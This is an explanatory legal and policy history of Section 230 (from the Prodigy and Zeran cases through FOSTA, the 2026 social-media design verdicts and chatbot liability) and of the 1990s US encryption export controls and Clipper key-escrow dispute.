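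The ruling penalized moderation, because a service that deleted some bad messages became liable for all the ones it missed, while a service that deleted nothing was liable only for those it knew about. Judge Ain anticipated this objection, writing that the fear of services giving up control "incorrectly presumes that the market will refuse to compensate" them for the extra risk. His forecast can't be tested, because Congress overrode the decision less than nine months later. The decision also came from a single trial judge, so other courts did not have to follow it.

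The accusation against Stratton Oakmont had substance. Its founder, Jordan Belfort, was later convicted of securities fraud. If Prodigy had deleted the messages as soon as the firm complained, it would have removed a useful warning to investors.

### From House bill to law

Chris Cox, a California Republican, started drafting a bill after reading about the Prodigy ruling in the Wall Street Journal, he told a Senate committee in *The PACT Act and Section 230* (Cox, 2020). He and Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, introduced the Internet Freedom and Family Empowerment Act in June 1995. On 4 August they offered it as an amendment to the House telecommunications bill. No member asked for the time set aside for opponents, so the two sponsors shared all 20 minutes. The House approved the amendment 420 to 4.

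Cox (2022), in *Section 230*, calls the 420–4 vote for the Cox–Wyden amendment a rebuke to Senator Exon's criminal provisions and writes that the House passed its bill without them. *House Adopts Exon-Like Speech Crimes, Also Adopts Cox/Wyden Amendment* (1995), an alert from the time, contradicts him. It reports that the House had also approved a package of some forty other changes, including new speech crimes resembling Exon's. Most members probably voted for that package for unrelated reasons. The 420–4 vote therefore shows that the House liked the Cox–Wyden approach, but it is weak evidence that the House rejected Exon's.

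Cox explains that House and Senate negotiators kept both measures because 84 senators had already voted for Exon's amendment and did not want to be seen reversing themselves on pornography.

The version printed in the Congressional Record (1995) would have barred the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephones and broadcasting, from regulating the internet at all. The negotiators dropped that ban from the final law. They also added a sentence barring lawsuits under any state law inconsistent with the section. Because defamation is mostly a matter of state law, this addition made the protection much stronger.

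### What Section 230 protects

Subsection (c)(1) covers material that stays up. It bars courts from treating a service or its users as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. If a diner posts a false review of a restaurant, the owner can sue the diner but not the review site. The site loses this protection if it helped to create the review, because anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing information counts as a provider of that information.

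Under subsection (c)(2), a service is not liable for restricting, in good faith, material that it considers obscene, violent, harassing or "otherwise objectionable", even if the First Amendment protects that material. The usual plaintiff is a user whose post the service deleted. The subsection also protects companies that supply filtering tools.

Neither subsection requires a service to moderate anything. Section 230 is therefore an immunity rather than a safe harbour, which a service would have to qualify for. It has exceptions for federal criminal law, intellectual property and communications privacy, and Congress added one for sex trafficking in 2018.

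How much a service can edit posts without losing immunity is less clear. Cox testified that a platform loses its immunity if it reviews and edits a post, unless it did so to restrict objectionable material. Courts have been more lenient, generally treating decisions to publish, withdraw or alter a user's post as ordinary editorial work that (c)(1) protects. In 2008 a federal appeals court set a limit in a case against Roommates.com, which had required people looking for housing to answer questions about their sex, sexual orientation and children. The court held that a site loses protection when it contributes materially to what makes the content unlawful.

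### What the sponsors forecast

The sponsors mainly predicted that companies would moderate more once moderation no longer put them at legal risk. In the House debate, recorded in the Congressional Record's *Text of Debate and Roll Call Vote from HR 1978* (1995), Cox argued that existing law created "a massive disincentive" for the companies best placed to help. Bob Goodlatte, a Virginia Republican, said that the court in the Prodigy case had in effect told services to stop policing content.

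They also expected better tools for parents. Wyden brought filtering products to the House floor and predicted that the market would equip parents while the FCC was still writing rules. The Orange County Register (1995) agreed in an editorial and predicted programs that parents could use without becoming computer experts.

The forecast about speech was vaguer. The bill's findings praised the internet as a forum for diverse political discussion, and Goodlatte argued that no service could edit the thousands of pages arriving each day. But when he described what families would gain, he listed the Library of Congress, universities, publishers and news sources. Nobody described a business built mainly on ordinary people's posts. The negotiators' report, reprinted in *47 USC 230's Legislative History*, gives overruling the Prodigy decision as a specific purpose and helping parents as the policy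 behind it, but does not mention increasing the amount of speech. Cox's later accounts give that benefit much more prominence, citing Yelp, Wikipedia and Facebook.

Two smaller forecasts are easier to check. Wyden said that the Senate's approach would lead to a flood of legal challenges while children went unprotected, and he was right. Cox expected technology to allow charging by use, which would ration capacity and let more people online without overcrowding. He was mostly wrong, at least about home connections, where flat monthly fees became normal.

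### Zeran v. America Online

In April 1995, six days after the Oklahoma City bombing, someone posted an advertisement on America Online (AOL) for T-shirts with offensive slogans about the attack. It told buyers to call "Ken" at the home number of Kenneth Zeran, a Seattle man who had nothing to do with the post. Zeran could not change the number because he ran his business from it. He complained to AOL, which promised to remove the message, but more messages followed. By 30 April he was getting an abusive call about every two minutes. A radio announcer then read out the first message, and Zeran received many death threats.

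Zeran sued AOL for acting too slowly after he told it about the messages. He accepted that Section 230 stopped courts from treating AOL as a publisher, but argued that AOL could still be liable as a distributor because it had been notified. Writing for a unanimous appeals court in *Zeran v. America Online*, Wilkinson (1997) rejected this argument. He reasoned that distributors are also publishers in defamation law, and differ only in the standard of liability that applies to them. Once AOL received a complaint, it had to decide whether to keep or withdraw the message, which is what a publisher does.

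The judge supported this reading with three forecasts about what would happen if a complaint were enough to create liability:

1. Services would remove messages whenever someone complained, whether or not they were defamatory, because keeping them was risky and deleting them was not.
2. Services would stop screening, since looking for bad material would give them knowledge of it and so expose them to lawsuits.
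3. Anyone who disliked another person's speech could threaten a service with liability at no cost.

The record suggests Congress had not foreseen this question. Nobody in the House debate mentioned a service that knew about a defamatory message and left it up. Cox told members that CompuServe had escaped liability because it was not a publisher, but he did not mention that it could have been liable if it had known about the defamation. The negotiators' report was about services that courts had penalised for restricting material, whereas AOL was accused of failing to restrict it.

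Critics have pressed this point ever since. FindLaw's *Zeran v. AOL* argues that the court went well beyond the statute and its history by finding a broad free-speech purpose in a provision written to encourage screening. Justice Clarence Thomas raised similar doubts in 2020. But the wording supports Judge Wilkinson, because Congress used the word "publisher" without making an exception for distributors. Florida's Supreme Court followed *Zeran* in *Doe v. AOL*, which concerned a man who had used AOL chat rooms to market sexual images of a boy. California's followed it in 2006 in *Barrett v. Rosenthal*, where the defendant was an individual who had reposted someone else's article. Congress probably did not plan the result in *Zeran*, but it had accepted it by 2002, when a House committee wrote that courts were interpreting the section correctly.

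### The copyright safe harbour as a comparison

Copyright law shows what might have happened under the rule Zeran wanted. In October 1998 the Digital Millennium Copyright Act gave services a safe harbour for infringing material that users upload. To keep it, a service must name an agent to receive complaints, have a policy of closing the accounts of repeat infringers, and promptly remove material when it receives a valid notice or otherwise learns of the infringement. The uploader can send a counter-notice, and the service then restores the material after 10 to 14 business days unless the copyright owner sues. The service has no general duty to look for infringement.

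| Rule | Before a complaint | After a complaint | Effect of moderating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publisher, as in *Stratton Oakmont* | Can be liable | Can be liable | Moderating made Prodigy a publisher |
| Distributor, as in *Cubby* | Liable only if it had reason to know | Can be liable | Heavy moderation risks publisher status |
| Section 230 after *Zeran* | Immune | Immune | None |
| Copyright safe harbour | Protected unless it knows of infringement | Protected if it removes the material promptly | Allowed, but may give the service knowledge |

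Evidence from copyright supports the first of Judge Wilkinson's forecasts. In a 2016 report, Jennifer Urban, Joe Karaganis and Brianna Schofield studied a random sample of more than 108 million removal requests, most of them sent to Google's search engine. They found that nearly a third of the requests were of questionable validity, and that about one in 25 targeted material that did not match the work supposedly copied. People have also used copyright notices to suppress criticism, as Wilkinson expected they would with notices generally.

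His forecast about screening failed there. In 2007 YouTube introduced Content ID, which compares uploads with a library of copyrighted works, although the safe harbour did not require it. User-generated services also grew enormously even though they had to process complaints.

Defamation would be harder to handle this way than copyright, because a company can compare a video with the original but usually cannot tell whether a dentist cheated a patient. Wrongful removals would therefore probably be more common. Even so, the copyright record suggests that the "impossible burden" Judge Wilkinson predicted was exaggerated, at least for large companies.

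### How the 1995 forecasts turned out

Voluntary moderation grew, as forecast, but to a scale that nobody in the House debate described. In a 2020 New York University report, Paul Barrett estimated that about 15,000 people reviewed material for Facebook, most of them for contractors. They dealt with about 3 million flagged items a day. Mark Zuckerberg had acknowledged that reviewers made the wrong decision in more than one case in ten, which would mean roughly 300,000 mistakes a day.

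Section 230 made this moderation legally safer, but advertisers and users also wanted it, and foreign laws increasingly required it. The section gave the same protection to sites that did not moderate. Its sponsors had removed a penalty for moderating and assumed that companies would then want to do it. Most large companies did, while some smaller sites attracted visitors by refusing to moderate.

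Better parental tools did arrive, but many parents never used them, so that forecast was partly borne out.

The volume of user-generated material far exceeded anything Congress discussed. It is hard to know how much of this the immunity caused. Since 2000, European Union law has protected hosts only if they act promptly once they know of illegal material, yet Europeans use many of the same platforms. Those platforms mostly began in the United States, however, and were already large when they expanded abroad. It is quite plausible that without Section 230 small sites would host less user material and remove more on demand, but Cox goes too far in claiming that millions of American websites could not host it at all.

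The sponsors said almost nothing about people who would be harmed by what other users posted. Cox assured the House that prosecutors could still punish "the truly guilty", but victims often cannot identify an anonymous poster, and prosecutors rarely pursue defamation. Zeran never sued the person who posted the messages, and his case against AOL failed.

The gap also affected victims of harassment. Matthew Herrick's former boyfriend impersonated him on the dating app Grindr and sent more than a thousand men to his home and workplace. Herrick complained to Grindr repeatedly and then sued. A federal appeals court ruled against him in 2019, holding that most of his claims concerned Grindr's handling of another user's content.

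Trafficking advertisements produced the strongest backlash. Three women sued Backpage, a classified-advertising site, alleging that traffickers had advertised them there when they were minors and that the company had designed its rules to help the traffickers. An appeals court held in 2016 that Section 230 barred their claims. Cox himself cites the case as an example of courts protecting a platform that seemed complicit.

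### FOSTA as a test of narrower immunity

Congress responded in April 2018 with the Allow States and Victims to Fight Online Sex Trafficking Act, known as FOSTA, which made three main changes. It became a federal crime to operate a website with intent to promote or facilitate prostitution. Victims could sue a service under federal trafficking law if the service's own conduct violated the criminal ban on trafficking. State prosecutors could also bring charges for conduct that violated these federal laws.

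The quickest effect was on lawful speech. Craigslist closed its entire personals section two days after the Senate vote, before the President signed the bill, saying it could not risk its other services. This closely matches Judge Wilkinson's prediction that companies facing liability would remove lawful material along with unlawful material.

The direct legal effect was small. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in June 2021 that prosecutors had used the new crime in only one case. Officials said this was because the law was fairly new and older laws on racketeering and money laundering worked well. Nobody had won restitution or damages under the new provisions, and a court had dismissed the only claim for damages the GAO found. Later plaintiffs have had mixed results. In 2022 an appeals court held that victims suing Reddit had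 to show the company itself had knowingly taken part in trafficking, which is difficult to prove against a general-purpose site.

FOSTA's effect on trafficking is hard to separate from the effect of the FBI's seizure of Backpage, which happened under existing statutes five days before the President signed the law. The GAO reported that the market then scattered across foreign sites, social media and messaging apps, which made it harder for police to gather evidence.

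Evidence about the safety of sex workers is suggestive at best. Craigslist opened its "erotic services" section in different cities at different times between 2002 and 2010. The economists Scott Cunningham, Gregory DeAngelo and John Tripp used this variation in a widely cited working paper, and estimated that the section reduced the murder rate of women by 10 to 17 per cent, perhaps because workers could screen clients and stay off the street. The design is sensible, but the estimate looks too large. Earlier research had found that sex workers made up only about 3 per cent of murdered women, so for the total to fall that much, murders of other women would also have to fall substantially.

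Danielle Blunt and Ariel Wolf surveyed 98 sex workers who worked online, and published the results in 2020. About 72 per cent reported greater economic instability after FOSTA, and about a third reported more violence from clients. Blunt and Wolf had no comparison group and recruited respondents through activist networks, so these figures may not hold for sex workers in general.

FOSTA's supporters expected it to give victims a remedy, but in its first three years it did not. Its opponents expected companies to remove lawful speech, and at least one large company did so immediately. However, FOSTA narrowed Section 230 in an unusual way, by combining a vague new crime with a civil claim that was hard to prove. A narrower duty, such as one to remove material that a court had already found defamatory, could work differently.

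### Suing over design

Plaintiffs have also avoided Section 230 by arguing that a product is dangerous whatever its users post. Herrick tried this against Grindr and lost, but the argument succeeded in a 2021 case against Snap, whose app had a filter that showed a user's speed. After three boys crashed at more than 100 miles an hour, the families of two of them sued. The appeals court let the case proceed because the parents blamed a feature Snap had built, and their claim did not depend on any message.

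The line is harder to draw for social media feeds. In 2023 a federal judge in California considered dozens of alleged defects individually. She allowed claims over weak parental controls and obstacles to deleting an account, but held that Section 230 blocked a claim about endless feeds. Companies argue that an endless feed is harmful only because of what is in it, while plaintiffs reply that the company chose to make it endless. The Supreme Court decided *Gonzalez v. Google* in 2023 without clarifying how Section 230 applies to recommendations. A year later a federal appeals court held that TikTok's recommendations were its own speech, so Section 230 did not protect them.

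Juries began deciding design cases in 2026. On 24 March, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, to pay $375 million for violating consumer-protection law (*Meta and YouTube found liable on all counts in landmark trial*, The Independent, 2026). The next day, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable to a 20-year-old woman known in court as K.G.M. The jurors had deliberated for more than 40 hours over nine days (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026).

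The questions put to the jury show how the plaintiff's lawyers avoided Section 230. The Los Angeles County Superior Court's *Verdict Form* (2026) asked whether YouTube was negligent in its "design or operation", whether that negligence was a substantial factor in harming K.G.M., and whether the company should have known of the danger to minors. The jury answered yes to all three. Daily Journal's *Landmark verdict targets social media design, awards $6 million* (2026) describes the case as a shift away from claims about content. Meta was responsible for 70 per cent of the $3 million in compensation and YouTube for the rest. Law360's *Jury Returns Verdict Of $6M In 'Addiction' Trial Against Meta, YouTube* (2026) reports that the jury awarded another $3 million in punitive damages, and that the suit accused the companies of failing to warn users.

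In June, the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict against Meta and Google, as MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026) reported. Both companies appealed in July, according to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict* (2026) and *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026).

The largest sum came from a settlement in August, when Meta agreed to pay $17 billion and add child-safety measures to end a trial and settle claims by 47 states, according to PBS News' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026). CBS News' *Meta settles lawsuit alleging that social media is addictive, averting November trial* (2026) reported that Meta settled with two more individual plaintiffs in October, shortly before a November trial in which Snap was also a defendant.

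These outcomes have made Section 230 much less valuable to large platforms, even though Congress has not changed its central wording. But the law is still uncertain, because a settlement creates no precedent and an appeals court could still decide that the Los Angeles verdict punished the companies for publishing their users' posts.

### Proposals to repeal the section

Some legislators want to remove the protection altogether. In 2024 the Republican chair of the House commerce committee, Cathy McMorris Rodgers, and its senior Democrat, Frank Pallone, proposed ending Section 230 after 2025, hoping a deadline would force companies to negotiate a replacement. In December 2025 Senators Dick Durbin and Lindsey Graham introduced a bill that would repeal Section 230 two years after the bill became law.

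Some supporters of repeal think platforms remove too little, and others think they remove too much. Cox gives examples from 2020, when Joe Biden complained that Facebook had left up false advertisements and the Trump administration complained of censorship. Repeal would especially disappoint the second group, because the First Amendment would still protect many decisions to remove posts.

Cox predicts that without Section 230, services would either severely restrict users' posts or stop moderating to avoid liability. The second option looks unrealistic for a company that depends on advertising. Courts might instead reject the reasoning in *Stratton Oakmont* and apply the distributor standard to everyone, which would produce something close to the rule Zeran wanted. Large companies could probably operate under that rule. A volunteer-run forum might close after a single lawsuit, even one it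 would eventually win, because it would lose the protection that now lets defendants end many cases before the expensive stages.

### Does Section 230 cover AI-generated text?

Both sponsors of Section 230 think that it does not protect AI companies from liability for what their models generate. In 2023 Cox told the Washington Post that the section would be no defence when ChatGPT creates unlawful content, because it protects a provider only if the provider did not help create or develop the material. Wyden said that the law was about hosting and organising users' speech and should not protect companies from the consequences of their own products. Justice Neil Gorsuch also suggested, during oral argument in *Gonzalez*, that AI which writes poetry or polemics goes beyond selecting or digesting other people's content.

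The best argument for applying Section 230 to chatbots is that a language model learns from text other people wrote and responds to a user's prompt. Search engines also process other people's words automatically, and courts have protected them. If a user asks a chatbot to turn an accusation into a polished paragraph, most of the harmful content comes from the user. The argument is much weaker when the model itself supplies the false claim. The statute's definition of a content provider covers anyone responsible even "in part" for creating information, and a company that trains and runs the model that wrote the sentence seems to fit it. A sponsor's statements decades later do not bind a court, but here the text supports the sponsors' reading.

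Courts decided early chatbot cases on grounds other than Section 230. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a journalist asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit, and it falsely stated that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement. OpenAI won in a Georgia court in May 2025 without relying on Section 230. The judge found that a reasonable reader would not have taken the output as fact, given the warnings and the journalist's own doubts, and that Walters had not shown negligence or damage.

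In the same month, a federal judge in Florida let a mother's case against Character.AI go ahead. Her 14-year-old son had killed himself after long conversations with one of its chatbots. The company argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output. The judge declined to accept that at such an early stage, and treated the app as a product for claims about its design. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026. The parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine made similar design claims against OpenAI in August 2025. The design theory that succeeded against social media may therefore matter more for chatbots than who wrote the words.

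### One false accusation, three routes

Suppose Dana Reed is a dentist with no criminal record, and a user of a review site writes that she "was convicted of insurance fraud". Reed can sue the user if she can find out who it is. Under *Zeran*, she cannot get damages from the site, even if she sends its operator court records proving the accusation false and the operator ignores her for a year.

Now a search tool picks up the review. If it displays the user's sentence with a link, the company that runs it is almost certainly immune. In *O'Kroley v. Fastcase*, decided in 2016, a Google search result had run two court cases together, so that a man's name appeared next to the words "indecency with a child". The appeals court held that Section 230 protected Google. An AI summary is a harder case because the tool writes a new sentence. If it accurately reports that one reviewer accuses Reed of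 fraud, the company can argue that the accusation still belongs to the reviewer. But if the review had said only that Reed was "under investigation" and the summary turned this into a conviction, the company's system would have added the most damaging part, and its claim to immunity would be weak under the reasoning in *Roommates.com*.

Finally, suppose someone asks a chatbot about local dentists and it invents the conviction, with no review behind it. Section 230 probably does not apply, because no other person provided the accusation, but Reed still has to win an ordinary defamation case. She must show that someone read the statement and could reasonably have believed it, that the company was at fault, and usually that the statement harmed her. Walters failed on these points. A complaint does not help Reed against the review site, but if she told the chatbot company about the error and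 the chatbot kept repeating it, the company would find it harder to deny fault, which could decide the case.

### New liability shields for AI developers

Since Section 230 probably won't protect much AI output, some policymakers have proposed new protection for developers. The White House's March 2026 legislative framework recommended barring states from penalising developers for a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models. Under this proposal, if a fraudster used a chatbot to write scam letters, a state could punish the fraudster but not the developer.

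This resembles the thinking behind Section 230. During the 1995 debate, Representative Zoe Lofgren compared Exon's bill to making a mailman liable for what is inside a plain brown envelope. The comparison fits AI less well because a mailman does not write the letter, while a chatbot may have written the scam and suggested improvements. Developers can also train a model to refuse some requests, which gives them more control over misuse than AOL had over its bulletin boards. The recommendation would not help the company in Reed's case, where the chatbot invented the accusation and no third party broke the law.

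Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, took the opposite approach in a discussion draft released the same week. It would end Section 230 after two years and require AI developers to take reasonable care to prevent foreseeable harm. Federal and state attorneys general and private individuals could sue over defective design or a failure to warn, which would in effect make the legal theory of the 2026 social-media trials part of federal AI law.

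Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, had proposed a middle course in June 2025. Her bill would protect developers from some civil suits when professionals such as doctors or lawyers use their systems, but only if developers publish information about how the models work and where they fail. This is closer to the copyright safe harbour than to Section 230. The copyright record suggests that companies can adapt to conditions on their legal protection and still grow. It also suggests that the details matter. A condition that is easy to meet may change little, and one that rewards excessive caution could lead developers to block useful and lawful answers.

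## Encryption export controls and key escrow

The encryption dispute was about what people kept private, while the disputes over indecency and liability were about what they published online. Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. Between 1993 and 1999 the Clinton administration tried to give the public strong encryption while still letting police read the data with a court order. No law restricted encryption inside the United States, so the administration relied mainly on export controls, which require a government licence before a product, software or technical knowledge goes abroad.

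### Keys and how long they last

An encryption key is a string of bits, each a 0 or a 1. The simplest way to break an encrypted message is to try every possible key, which is called brute force. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so a 56-bit key takes 65,536 times as long to find as a 40-bit key.

The 1990s argument centred on the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a 56-bit system that became a federal standard in 1977. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation broke a DES message in 56 hours with a machine that tested 88 billion keys a second and cost less than $250,000 to build. The team was a little lucky to find the key after searching only about a quarter of the possible keys.

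| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try them all at 88 billion a second |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | About 1.1 trillion | About 12 seconds |
| 56 bits | About 72,000 trillion | About nine and a half days |
| 128 bits | About 340 trillion trillion trillion | More than 100 billion billion years |

Volunteers who pooled their computers over the internet had needed 96 days for the same task in 1997 and 41 days in early 1998, according to EFF (1999).

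The government had described DES as much harder to break. Denning (1997), in *Encryption Policy and Market Trends*, reported an NSA estimate that a $30 million Cray supercomputer would need a year and 87.5 days to find one key. That may have been right for a Cray, but a serious attacker would build a machine for the purpose. The cryptographer Michael Wiener had published a design for one in 1993, estimating that it would cost $1 million and find a key in three and a half hours.

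A long key does not make a product secure if the rest of it is badly made. Denning also describes how Ian Goldberg and David Wagner worked out the keys Netscape's web browser generated in less than a minute, because the keys were not random enough.

### From the munitions list to the Clipper chip

Until late 1996 the State Department kept encryption on the US Munitions List. It generally refused to license exports of encryption with keys longer than 40 bits, except to banks and the foreign subsidiaries of American companies. Americans could use any encryption within the United States. But the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology* explains that most companies did not want to sell two versions of a product, so the export limit also affected what Americans bought.

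*Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), a National Research Council study ordered by Congress, reports that Netscape sold a boxed browser with 128-bit encryption in American shops and offered a weaker version for download. Far more Americans used the download because it was easier to get. Microsoft shipped Windows NT 4 worldwide with a 40-bit module, which American customers could replace but often did not. Writing a second version of a product was fairly cheap, but marketing and supporting it was expensive.

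The FBI was more worried about encryption inside the United States. Jarvis and Martin, in *A Milestone in Encryption Control*, quote a classified FBI paper from 1992, which warned that unregulated encryption would create an "electronic sanctuary" for criminals. In April 1993 the White House announced its answer, a government-designed chip for telephones called Clipper. The chip relied on key escrow, in which a third party holds a copy of the key so that officials can obtain it. The system was meant to work as follows:

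1. For each call, the two telephones agreed on a new 80-bit key and encrypted the conversation with it.
2. The chip also transmitted a block of data containing its serial number and a copy of the call's key, which it had locked with a second key unique to that chip.
3. The government had split the chip's unique key into two parts. The Treasury Department held one part and the National Institute of Standards and Technology held the other.
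4. Police with a court order could record the call, read the serial number, collect both parts and unlock the call's key.

Companies objected above all to government agencies holding the keys. The design also had a technical flaw, which Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found in 1994. The receiving chip checked the block of data with a code only 16 bits long, so a user could try tens of thousands of values and produce a fake block that the chip accepted. The user could then keep the strong encryption without giving the police access.

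Walker (1994), testifying for a computer-security company, predicted that Clipper would be expensive and would "yield few if any results". The forecast proved correct. The government adopted Clipper for its own sensitive calls, but the private market never adopted it.

### The 1996 offer and the retreat

The administration kept changing who would hold the keys. In July 1994 it agreed to consider private companies as escrow agents. By 1996 officials were calling the scheme "key recovery", to stress that an owner who lost a key could get it back. The scheme would let some large organisations hold their own keys.

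On 1 October 1996 Gore offered to let companies export 56-bit products such as DES without key recovery for two years, after a single review. In return they had to develop products with key recovery, and the government would renew their licences every six months only if they were making progress. Products that already had key recovery could use keys of any length. Responsibility for commercial encryption also moved from the State Department to the Commerce Department.

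Eleven companies, including Apple and IBM, formed an alliance to work on key recovery, and it grew to more than fifty members. Many members may not have been committed to it. Jim Bidzos, head of the encryption company RSA, was a member, but in September 1997 he wrote in the New York Times that the plan was like handing the government the keys to people's personal and professional lives. That month the FBI's director asked Congress to require key recovery in every encryption product made in or imported into the United States. Gore replied that this was the FBI's view and that the administration's policy had not changed.

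The administration then relaxed the controls in stages. In September 1998, two months after the DES demonstration, it announced that companies could export 56-bit products to most countries without key recovery. A year later it dropped the key recovery requirement for products with longer keys too. Under the rules of 14 January 2000, companies could export retail encryption of any strength after a technical review, except to seven countries that the United States accused of supporting terrorism. Sales to foreign governments still needed a licence. The rules also lifted restrictions on exporting source code if its authors published it and charged no royalty.

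### Code as speech

For years, people could freely export encryption code from the United States in a book but needed a licence to export the same code on a disk. Philip Karn, an engineer, challenged this rule after the State Department cleared a cryptography textbook for export but classed a disk of its programs as a "defense article". A judge in Washington dismissed his case in March 1996. Other people used the exemption for books to get around the controls. *Statement Before the Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (Denning and Baugh, 1997) describes how dozens of volunteers scanned the printed code of Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program with 128-bit keys, and put it on a server in Norway.

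Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student, had more success than Karn. He wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle, and the State Department told him he needed a licence. Judge Marilyn Patel ruled in 1996 that source code is speech. She held that the licensing system was a prior restraint, a rule that makes people get permission before they speak. The system set no deadline for officials to decide and gave applicants no way to appeal to a court. An appeals court upheld her in May 1999, but it later agreed to rehear the case and withdrew its opinion, so the best-known ruling that code is speech is not a binding precedent. The 2000 rules then removed most of the dispute.

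Peter Junger, a law professor, feared that teaching encryption to foreign students might count as exporting it. He challenged the export rules in court and lost in July 1998. According to the Federalist Society's *Encryption Technology* (1998), the judge found that a program is "inherently functional" because it makes a computer do something, and that it is not expressive enough for First Amendment protection. An appeals court reversed that ruling in April 2000, holding that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The court did not decide whether the export rules were lawful, and a government can still regulate protected speech if its reasons are strong enough.

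### Why key escrow failed

Jarvis and Martin interviewed 11 participants in the dispute and concluded that industry's fear of losing foreign sales was decisive. Bruce McConnell, who co-chaired the White House's committee on encryption, called industry "the strongest voice and the biggest factor" and said that policy papers for the President never mentioned the court cases. Stewart Baker, the NSA's former top lawyer, thought privacy groups would have lost alone but were formidable in alliance with Silicon Valley. Only Richard George, a former technical director at the NSA, played down industry's influence. He thought the court rulings had mattered most.

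The interviews are valuable, but they took place more than twenty years later, and some interviewees had reason to exaggerate their own part. Bidzos, for example, credited the lobbying he had helped organise. The study also treats the policy as dead by late 1997, but the administration demanded key recovery for the strongest products until September 1999, four months after the appeals court ruled for Bernstein. By then 257 members of the House, a majority, had sponsored a bill to loosen the controls. The courts and Congress may therefore have had more to do with the final retreat than the interviews suggest.

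Foreign governments also mattered, because a company could hardly sell encryption abroad if American officials held the keys, unless other countries adopted similar systems. In 1997 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly rich countries, agreed only that national policies "may" allow access to keys. Some interviewees remembered this as a rejection, though the text left each country free to choose. The European Commission was openly sceptical later that year.

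Industry's objection was powerful partly because the scheme was voluntary. William Reinsch, who ran export controls at the Commerce Department, said everyone understood that it would not work if companies did not want it to. Baker suspected that an international version might have been acceptable, with Turkish courts, for example, controlling the keys to products sold in Turkey. But industry's claim that such a version would fail persuaded officials without being tested, and "nobody looked too closely" at it.

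### Did encryption devastate crime-fighting?

In *Encryption Statement of Louis J. Freeh* (Freeh, 1997), the FBI director gave senators the bureau's central forecast, that the widespread use of encryption without key recovery "ultimately will devastate our ability to fight crime and prevent terrorism". Encryption had frustrated 5 FBI wiretaps in 1995 and 12 in 1996. The number of computer cases involving encryption or password protection had risen from 20 to 140 in three years, or from 2 to 7 per cent of the total.

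His examples were weaker than they sounded. They included the spy Aldrich Ames, whom Russian intelligence had told to encrypt his files, and Ramzi Yousef's plot to blow up 11 airliners. Denning and Baugh reported that investigators had got through the encryption in both cases, and that Yousef could have been convicted without the encrypted files. In most of the cases they collected, police had obtained the key by consent, found it on a disk, guessed the password or used other evidence. Encryption could still delay an investigation for months or years.

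Denning and Baugh estimated that American investigators had met encryption in 250 to 500 computer searches in 1996, and that the number was growing by 50 to 100 per cent a year. The FBI had found encryption in 5 to 6 per cent of about 2,000 cases, and Denning and Baugh made their rough estimate by applying the lower figure to a guess at the national total. If the low estimate had grown at the low rate, it would have reached about 1,270 cases in 2000 and 1.25 million in 2017. The high estimate at the high rate gives 8,000 in 2000 and more than a billion in 2017, which is three times the population of the United States. Denning and Baugh did not say how long the growth would last, and the higher rate plainly could not continue for long.

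Later counts measure different things, so none of them is a direct check.

| Source | Year | Count | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeh | 1996 | 12 | FBI wiretaps that encryption frustrated |
| Denning and Baugh | 1996 | 250–500 | American computer searches that met encryption, whether or not police got through it |
| The Register (2000) | 1999 | 53 | FBI cases in which technicians could not decrypt files, as the director told the Senate |
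| Federal courts' wiretap report | 2000 | 22, all readable | Federal and state wiretaps that met encryption |
| Federal courts' wiretap report | 2018 | 220, of which 192 unreadable | Federal and state wiretaps that met encryption |
| FBI, as corrected in 2018 | 2017 | Probably 1,000–2,000 | Locked devices that the FBI could not open |

The FBI first put the number of locked devices in 2017 at nearly 7,800, then admitted that it had counted many of them more than once. Encryption affected fewer than one in twelve of the 2,937 wiretaps that judges authorised in 2018, but this figure probably understates how often encryption hinders police, because they seldom seek a wiretap on a service they already know they cannot read.

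Denning and Baugh's forecast was partly right. Encounters with encryption have become routine because phones and messaging apps now encrypt data by default, and the forecast's lower path for encounters may not be far wrong. Denning and Baugh also correctly said that features built into popular products would matter more than add-on programs.

Police found other sources of evidence, such as location records, cloud backups and messages from the other person's phone. More than 2,000 American agencies have bought tools that extract data from phones. In 2020 French and Dutch police broke into EncroChat, an encrypted phone network popular with criminals, and by 2023 the operation had led to more than 6,500 arrests. Police in the United States cleared a little under half of violent crimes in both 1997 and 2019, and the violent-crime rate fell by more than a third between those years. Falling crime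 is hard to reconcile with a devastated police force, but it does not show that encryption did no harm, because crime has many causes. Freeh's forecast was wrong in the strong form he gave it, but he was right that encryption would block a growing number of investigations.

### The forecasts of lost sales

Companies warned that the controls would send customers to foreign suppliers. CCIA (1997), a trade association for computer and communications firms, asked whether consumers would choose a computer labelled "FBI INSIDE" or a secure one made elsewhere. The best-known estimate came from a study sponsored by thirteen large technology companies, which predicted that American firms would lose up to 30 per cent of $200 billion in expected computer-system sales in 2000. A newspaper reported the estimate in January 1996, and DRG (1996) copied the item to a mailing list in *Encryption sales ban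 costs U.S. $60 billion*.

The estimate assumed that a customer who could not get strong encryption would reject the whole computer system. That sometimes happened. A presidential advisory committee reported in 1998 that business customers treated encryption as a "checklist item" whose absence could end a deal. But according to the National Research Council, about half of American information-technology sales were to foreign customers. If that was also true of the $200 billion, a $60 billion loss would have been 60 per cent of all foreign sales.

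Official estimates were much lower. A 1996 study by the Commerce Department and the NSA judged that the controls probably had a negligible effect on American companies' foreign market share in general-purpose software. Like the 13 companies, both agencies had an interest in the answer they gave. The research council's committee, which was more independent, estimated the loss at no less than a few hundred million dollars a year.

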